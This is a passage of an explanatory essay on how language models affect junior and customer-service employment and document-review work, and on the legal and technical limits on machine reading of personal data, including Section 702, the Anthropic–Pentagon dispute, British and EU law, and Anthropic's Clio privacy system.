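If firms are shrinking by not hiring, young people should be affected first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies US payroll records from the company ADP and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Most of the gap comes from weaker hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

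Customer service follows the same pattern. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard, last updated in October 2026, shows noticeable declines among customer service representatives in the two youngest age groups (30 or under) and growth in every older group. Some of that growth may come from ageing, since a representative who was 29 when ChatGPT came out is now in an older group.

This and the finding that AI helps novices most can both be true, because the software company's novices already had jobs. A manager who needs fewer agents can get a lot from the novices already on the team and stop recruiting. Punongbayan adds that if software handles the simple cases that recruits used to learn on, firms will need another way to train them, such as paid apprenticeships.

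The payroll data do not show that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks rather than work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

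Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises other research that gives reasons to doubt the AI explanation. A study in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. Another study traced the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total US employment. The Danish result especially weakens the AI explanation, although employees can use a chatbot without their firm's encouragement.

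### Firms that reversed their cuts

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, as Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports. Weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised, saying its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

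The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak support for the decision. It works out to about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, while the agents in the scoring example each took 300 a week. At that pace, seven people could handle all 2,000 calls. Even if the bank's calls took three times as long, 20 people would be enough. For the remaining jobs, the bank must have relied on some other assumption, which it has not published.

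The reversal was also small. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank was likely to have shed 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, and that Australia's four largest banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 since September 2025. The union blames both AI and offshoring. These totals are poor evidence about call centres because they cover all kinds of bank work and nobody has published a breakdown by cause.

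Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also changed its mind about relying so heavily on AI for customer service. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality", as Vice's *This company replaced workers with AI* reports. Klarna gave some of the work back to people and considered bringing in gig workers to answer customers from home, but it also kept expanding the AI system. By November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the system was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to CXM (2025).

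The Washington Times (2026) reports that customers' complaints have led other firms to rehire quietly, often into redefined roles. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire for similar work under different job titles. The new titles would make this prediction hard to check. Gartner also says that most recent cuts had more to do with the economy than with automation alone. If so, the economy may also explain some of the rehiring.

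### Contract lawyers and the cost of discovery

Contract lawyers are qualified lawyers hired by the hour through staffing agencies for a single project, usually a document review. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), one of them, David Lola, sought overtime pay for 15 months of review in North Carolina at $25 an hour. US law denies overtime to people practising law. Lola argued that he had only looked for search terms, sorted documents into set categories and blacked out passages as instructed. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed, reasoning that someone who does only what a machine could do is not practising law.

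Document review required a lot of work because it was the one stage of discovery in which every extra document took up a person's time. Computers could copy and convert files in bulk, and they got cheaper, while people kept reading at much the same speed. In RAND's 2012 survey, review accounted for 73 per cent of the cost of producing documents. Halving the cost of the other stages alone would have raised that share to 84 per cent.

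If a model cut the cost of legal review by 90 per cent, the total bill would fall by about two-thirds, and the share spent on collection and processing would rise from about a quarter to nearly 80 per cent. The remaining paid work would shift from people who read documents towards people who extract and prepare data.

### The 2011 predictions and what followed

Predictions that software would replace lawyers who review documents are at least 15 years old. In March 2011 the *New York Times* ran John Markoff's article "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold such software, estimated in the article that one lawyer could do work that had once needed 500.

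The legal profession kept growing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 728,000 lawyers in 2010 and 859,000 in 2023, a rise of 18 per cent. The number of paralegals, whose jobs might seem more exposed, rose 43 per cent, from about 256,000 to 366,000. These figures rule out a collapse in legal employment, but they do not show what happened to document reviewers, whom the Bureau does not count separately. Contract review could have shrunk by half without noticeably changing the total number of lawyers.

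The older software also saved less reading than Lynch expected. In the Redgrave comparison, active-learning software still queued 76 per cent of the documents for lawyers to read, though the case was a difficult one. Email kept making collections larger, so lawyers could skip a larger share of each one and still have as much to read as before.

Language models make it harder for demand to keep up with the hours saved. If every review saved as large a share of lawyers' hours as the model-based one at Redgrave, clients would need to order about 62 times as much review to keep the same number of lawyers busy. The plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case showed that some extra demand exists, but the cost of preparing files limits it. The multiple would be much smaller at firms where people check every flagged document.

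The rates clients pay for human review are only weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, the low end of the usual rate for remote reviewers was no more than the $25 an hour that Lola had earned more than a decade earlier, even before adjusting for inflation or subtracting the agency's share. That suggests a weak market for this work, but remote working and a surplus of lawyers could explain it just as well as AI, and the comparison rests on only one man's pay.

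Junior hiring at law firms has not collapsed either. The National Association for Law Placement found that about 93 per cent of US law graduates from the class of 2024 had jobs ten months later, a record. But large firms choose many of their recruits two years before they start, so this figure is weak evidence of what firms expected AI to do by 2026. It also doesn't show whether new lawyers still learn a case by reading its documents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach. Labelling documents from written instructions relies almost entirely on such knowledge, while taking a witness's evidence depends more on experience.

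The US government expects customer service jobs to keep declining until 2034, while total employment grows by 3.1 per cent, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Nobody publishes a comparable forecast for contract reviewers.

### Who keeps the savings

Klarna has published the clearest figures for a single company. It reports that between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, its revenue rose 104 per cent, its operating expenses fell 8 per cent and its headcount fell 49 per cent. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, put the saving from the customer service system at around $60 million. The company and its shareholders appear to have kept much of the benefit, though these figures do not show how much reached shops or borrowers through lower charges.

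When a company outsources its support, who gains first from faster work depends on the contract. A client that pays by the hour saves money when agents work faster. If it pays for each solved problem, the outsourcing firm keeps the savings until the client negotiates a lower price. Revelio Labs reports that Teleperformance, now called TP, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of a competitor, TaskUs, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Neither figure measures how much of the savings clients will receive.

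In legal review, vendors take a visible share of the saving, because they usually charge clients well above the model fees. The difference has to cover software, support and sales as well as profit. Clients usually still pay less than they would for human readers. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when review takes fewer hours, so it has a reason to switch to a fixed fee and keep some of the saving itself.

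There is little sign that workers have gained. In the payroll data, the changes since 2022 have mainly been in who has a job, and base pay has changed little. At the software company, agents' chats, especially those of the best agents, were useful for training the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether firms should pay workers for that data. They also warn that if top agents come to rely on the assistant's suggestions, later versions will have fewer original answers to learn from.

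## Which rules could limit reading as well as collection

The software company could train its assistant on its agents' chats because it already had them. Most surveillance law applies earlier, when someone obtains the data, such as when police tap a phone, open a letter or demand a customer's records. An agency or company that holds data lawfully can usually read as much of that data as it can afford to. Even the special rules for Section 702 apply only when an analyst runs a query, and by then a machine may already have labelled every message.

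Legislators can write rules about what agencies do with documents after collecting them. The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest. On its face, that covers a label such as "organising a protest" in a named student's file, however the agency got her email. But an agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person authorises it, or if it is relevant to authorised law enforcement. The last exception could cover much of what investigators do.

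### Warrants for searching Section 702 data

Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, wants officials to get a court's approval before they search data collected under Section 702 for an American's messages. Goitein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January that agencies made more than 13,000 known searches of this kind in 2024. To target a particular American's email for collection, the government would need a warrant in a criminal case or an individual order from the surveillance court in an intelligence case. It needs neither under Section 702, because it collects the email while targeting a foreigner and then finds it by searching for the American's name.

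The last public figure for the yearly intake, about 250 million communications, dates from 2011. The number of targets more than tripled between 2013 and 2024, and Goitein estimates that the intake is now closer to a billion a year.

The security argument against requiring a warrant is that officials often search before they have grounds to suspect anyone. The Congressional Research Service quotes the intelligence director's office as saying that a search for an American is often the first step in detecting a threat, when agents "may not have probable cause". A warrant would also be hard to get for a search about a possible victim. The FBI ran about 1.9 million searches in 2021 to find people whom foreign hackers might attack, and it presumably had no reason to think most of those people had done anything wrong.

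Supporters of Section 702 also point to its general value. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* says it has saved lives. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites NPR for the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but weak ones for searching Americans' messages without a warrant, since a warrant rule would not restrict that collection.

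One judge has examined how needing a warrant would have affected an actual investigation. In the *Hasbajrami* case, the judge found that the searches had taken place over many months and that the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered the investigation. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. One case cannot show how often a delay would matter, and critics of the ruling fear that the government could simply claim urgency next time. In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212-212 tie.

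Congress must also decide what would trigger the requirement. It could apply when an analyst searches with a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address. This version would not have protected the Ohio student, because the analyst who asked for every email labelled "organising a protest" used no such term. Alternatively, the requirement could apply when an official wants to open an American's message, however the message was found. That would protect her even if a model had found her email by its meaning, although an analyst might struggle to tell, without reading the email, that its writer was American.

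Neither version would stop a machine from labelling the email or protect the student's cousin in Lagos. A warrant rule also needs a reliable log of searches. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court's permission before opening Americans' Section 702 data in some criminal investigations, but Goitein reports that the bureau never complied.

### The lapse and the push to renew

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House had failed to pass a short extension the day before. Collection continues because the law lets existing court authorisations run until they expire. In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved the current one for a year, and the Brennan Center calculates that it will end on 17 March 2027. Until then, companies must still hand over data and are still protected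 from lawsuits for doing so, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before the new Congress arrived in January, warning that waiting would lead to "a very different 702".

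The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected on 12 November. They wanted a separate debate, a court order for searches of Americans' messages and a limit on government purchases of personal data. By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision. The warrant bills now before Congress will expire unless members pass them before the session ends in early January.

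If the authority lapses, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so it could not apply for all of them. The Congressional Research Service adds that agencies would probably also need individual orders to search the data they already hold for information about Americans, so the lapse would limit reading as well as collection. But in June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill any gap.

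### Data that the government can buy

Goitein warns that agencies could get around new limits on Section 702 by using other powers or by buying data. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they look at, and data brokers collect and resell these records. A 1986 statute restricts when phone and email companies can voluntarily give the government their customers' records, but it does not cover most brokers.

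The leading constitutional case on location records is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies around Detroit had obtained 127 days of records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, showing 12,898 locations. They had a court order, but it required less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that they had needed a warrant. Sharing his movements with his phone companies would normally have ended Carpenter's constitutional protection, but the majority made an exception because the records gave "an intimate window into a person's life".

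That reasoning resembles Amodei's argument about harmless facts that add up to a detailed picture. But the police in *Carpenter* had forced a company to hand over the records, whereas brokers sell data willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency has argued that the ruling does not require a warrant for data it buys. In a January 2021 letter cited by Just Security, the agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search US phone location data five times in two and a half years. Such approvals were rare, but the agency itself granted them and could grant more.

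The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill. Opponents argued that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data while American investigators could not. This is a fair complaint about the market, but a government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest or deport people.

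In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. A ban on buying commercial data would remove much of the material available to such a tool. But the ban would control only how agencies obtain data, so a model could still read whatever they had collected for another reason, such as visa applications or staff email.

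### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the law sets no limit, the model's supplier can try to set one. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute, largely from uncontested evidence.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

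On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or might use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

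Hegseth argued that a supplier should not have "veto power" over military operations. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic argued that some mass surveillance is legal, because Congress wrote the law before models could read so much. If so, the clause would have restricted the Pentagon more than existing law did. Anthropic also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either use and might collect more about Americans than its user intended. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported the company in court, citing how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

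Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. In California it won a temporary order in March and most of its claims on 27 August. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had misused the first of the two laws. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, The Volokh Conspiracy reports. On 25 September it upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,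 argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, but no decision had appeared by early December.

The California record also shows that the disputed clause could do little by itself. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government version of Claude scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The court called the restriction "a purely contractual limit". If an official had broken it, Anthropic would have had to learn of the breach from someone else.

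### What OpenAI's contract forbids

By 2 March 2026, OpenAI had its own contract to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Just Security quotes three passages that limit surveillance.

| Wording in the contract | What it appears to forbid | What it may allow |
|---|---|---|
| "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | A project to watch people in the United States | Reading Americans' messages collected while targeting foreigners |
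| "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring without any rules | Monitoring under rules, even weak ones |
| "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought data | Buying location records to follow an American | Reading data that the Pentagon bought for another purpose |

The first two passages refer to existing law, so they do little about Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date. "Intentionally" is a familiar limit in surveillance law, where an agency may not deliberately target an American but may keep some of what it collects about Americans by accident. A model that reads a whole store can extract a lot of information about people nobody intended to watch. "Unconstrained" is an even weaker limit, because almost any internal policy is a constraint.

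The third passage goes further than current statutes because it covers data the Pentagon could otherwise buy and use without a court order. It is the best evidence that a supplier can close a legal gap before Congress does. But "deliberate" raises the same problem as "intentionally", and an agency could say it was studying a whole population and tracking nobody in particular.

A contract is much easier to change than a statute. Companies can write new terms within weeks when their models improve, but they can also quietly drop terms to win a sale. The people under surveillance have not signed the contract and usually could not sue to enforce it. An agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another, as the Pentagon did. It can also download an open model, like the one Santa Clara's researchers used to read 5.2 million pages, and run it without a supplier's supervision.

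The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that voters, not companies, should decide what the military may do. That is a reason for Congress to write the limit into law rather than leave it out. A statute could bind every agency, cover every model, require logs, and give people harmed by a violation a way to complain. Until then, contracts are useful mainly because the public can learn from negotiations like Anthropic's that a gap exists.

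### Britain's rules on examining data

British law comes closer to limiting reading. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk under a warrant that a minister issues and a judge approves. It sets separate rules for selecting which intercepted messages an officer may examine. The selection must serve a purpose listed in the warrant and be necessary and proportionate. An officer needs a further warrant, also approved by a judge, to find the content of messages to or from someone known to be in the British Islands by searching for that person's details.

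This is close to what Goitein wants in the United States. Like the narrower American proposal, though, it covers only searches that use a person's details, so it would not cover an officer who asks a model for every message about organising a protest. The Act does not mention language models, which leaves room to argue about how much a machine may sort or label before an officer selects anything.

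Under the Act, agencies also need a warrant to keep or examine a large dataset that is mostly about people of no intelligence interest, whether they bought it from a broker or got it from another department or a secret source. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge can approve a category of these datasets, and an agency can then add more to it without going back to the judge each time. The government said that agencies needed to work faster with material that others could freely use. But public posts that seem harmless separately can still identify their author when a model reads them together.

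The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain, also considers the reading stage separately. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it divided bulk interception into stages in which the agency gathers messages, filters them, has analysts examine some, and keeps or shares the results. The court held that the right to privacy applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the agency gets closer to examining a particular person's messages. This contradicts Posner's claim that nothing happens until a person looks, although the court agreed that human examination is more serious. Britain lost the case, which concerned an earlier law, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception.

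### What European data law and the AI Act cover

For companies and ordinary public bodies, the most important limit on reading is in the GDPR. Its definition of "processing" covers almost anything done with personal data, including storing, organising and consulting it, and is much broader than the NSA's. A machine's labelling therefore counts even if nobody sees the labels. An organisation must have a legal basis for processing data, and may not use it in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. A firm could have a model sort a customer's complaint about a charger, but would find it harder to justify having the model infer whether the customer was ill or in debt. UK law contains a similar rule.

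Letting organisations write their own purposes weakens this rule, because they often use broad terms such as "improving our services". Regulators then have to find out what a model did inside a private system.

Spy agencies are mostly outside these rules. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and British law lets a minister sign a certificate that exempts intelligence data from many data-protection duties. In a case that Privacy International won in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a government makes phone companies hand over customers' data in bulk, even for national security. But the ruling again limits how a state obtains data, and has little effect on how its agencies read the data afterwards.

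The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may therefore not cover a spy agency's use of a model, even though it covers a police force's use of the same one.

Even outside national security, the Act does not ban reading at scale. It prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or traits. It also prohibits most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, but this ban does not cover software like Aware's, which estimates employees' mood from their written messages.

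The Act treats some other uses as high-risk, including monitoring workers' performance and helping officials to examine asylum applications. The organisations involved must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk are exempt, unless they profile people. If an EU country introduced a tool like the Home Office's asylum summaries, its government might argue that the tool only prepares a file for a caseworker. If a summary left out the decisive fact on page 38, that would be a good reason to reject the argument.

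### Encryption and deletion

Technical limits can work even where the law has an exception. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys to a message on the users' devices, so the company carrying the message cannot hand over its content, even under a legal order. When a grand jury demanded information about an account on the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the time the account was created and the date it last connected.

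Encryption usually leaves some information exposed, such as who has an account and when it connects. Many people keep backups with a company that holds the keys. Anyone at either end of a conversation can run a model over the decrypted messages, and the messages are no longer protected if a phone's assistant sends them elsewhere to be summarised. Governments can also push companies to weaken encryption. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the UK government demanded access under the Investigatory Powers Act.

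Deletion can limit reading where encryption cannot, as in a support queue. If an organisation deletes messages after a year, a cheaper or better model that arrives later cannot read them. The organisation also has to delete the summaries, labels and lists of numbers used for searching by meaning that earlier models produced from those messages. A firm that deletes the student's email but keeps the label "organising a protest" beside her name has kept the information most likely to hurt her.

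Deleting records can also destroy evidence and history. If Santa Clara County had deleted its old deeds, nobody could have measured how widely racial covenants had spread. Courts sometimes block deletion to preserve evidence. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because news organisations suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them. The order ended later that year, but while it lasted, users could not rely on the company's promise to delete their chats.

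### How Clio hides individual users

Another technical approach is to let a model read everything but show people only grouped results. Anthropic's Clio is a well-documented example. A model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the language and what the user wanted. It is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. Software then converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones, much as it does when searching by meaning.

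A model then reads a sample of the descriptions in each group and writes a title and summary, again without identifying details. Clio removes any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Next, a model checks the remaining summaries for private information and removes those that might expose someone. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse without seeing the original conversations. In Anthropic's test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

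The minimum group size is easy to understand but imperfect, because it counts accounts and cannot guarantee that they belong to different people. Suppose the minimum is 20 accounts, and someone outside the company wants to learn about one user's illness. If the published results include groups that small, the attacker could open 19 accounts and write messages resembling what the user might say. The user's conversation could then appear in a group that meets the minimum, with a summary that reveals a detail from it.

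The other safeguards depend on a model following instructions. If it fails to recognise that a nickname identifies someone, the model that checks the summary may well miss it too, since models often make the same mistakes. A summary about a large group can also expose its members without naming them. For example, an employer that learned 40 people at one warehouse were discussing a union could send managers there.

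Clio also cannot prevent its operator from tracing a pattern back to particular accounts. Anthropic did this when it used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam, which it then removed. That was a sensible use, but it shows that users' privacy depends on who is allowed to trace patterns to accounts, as well as on the size of the groups.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee for published figures. The software adds random noise so that including or removing one person barely changes what anyone could learn. For any two collections D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S, a system M must satisfy:

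P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows everything about everyone else, so it would withstand the 19 false accounts.

The noise makes small counts unreliable. With a common method and ε at 0.1, a published count would be wrong by about 10 on average, assuming each customer counts once. A firm could still see that roughly 300 customers had complained about a hot charger. If only five had reported a fire, the noise would hide their reports, and someone would have to read the messages to find them.
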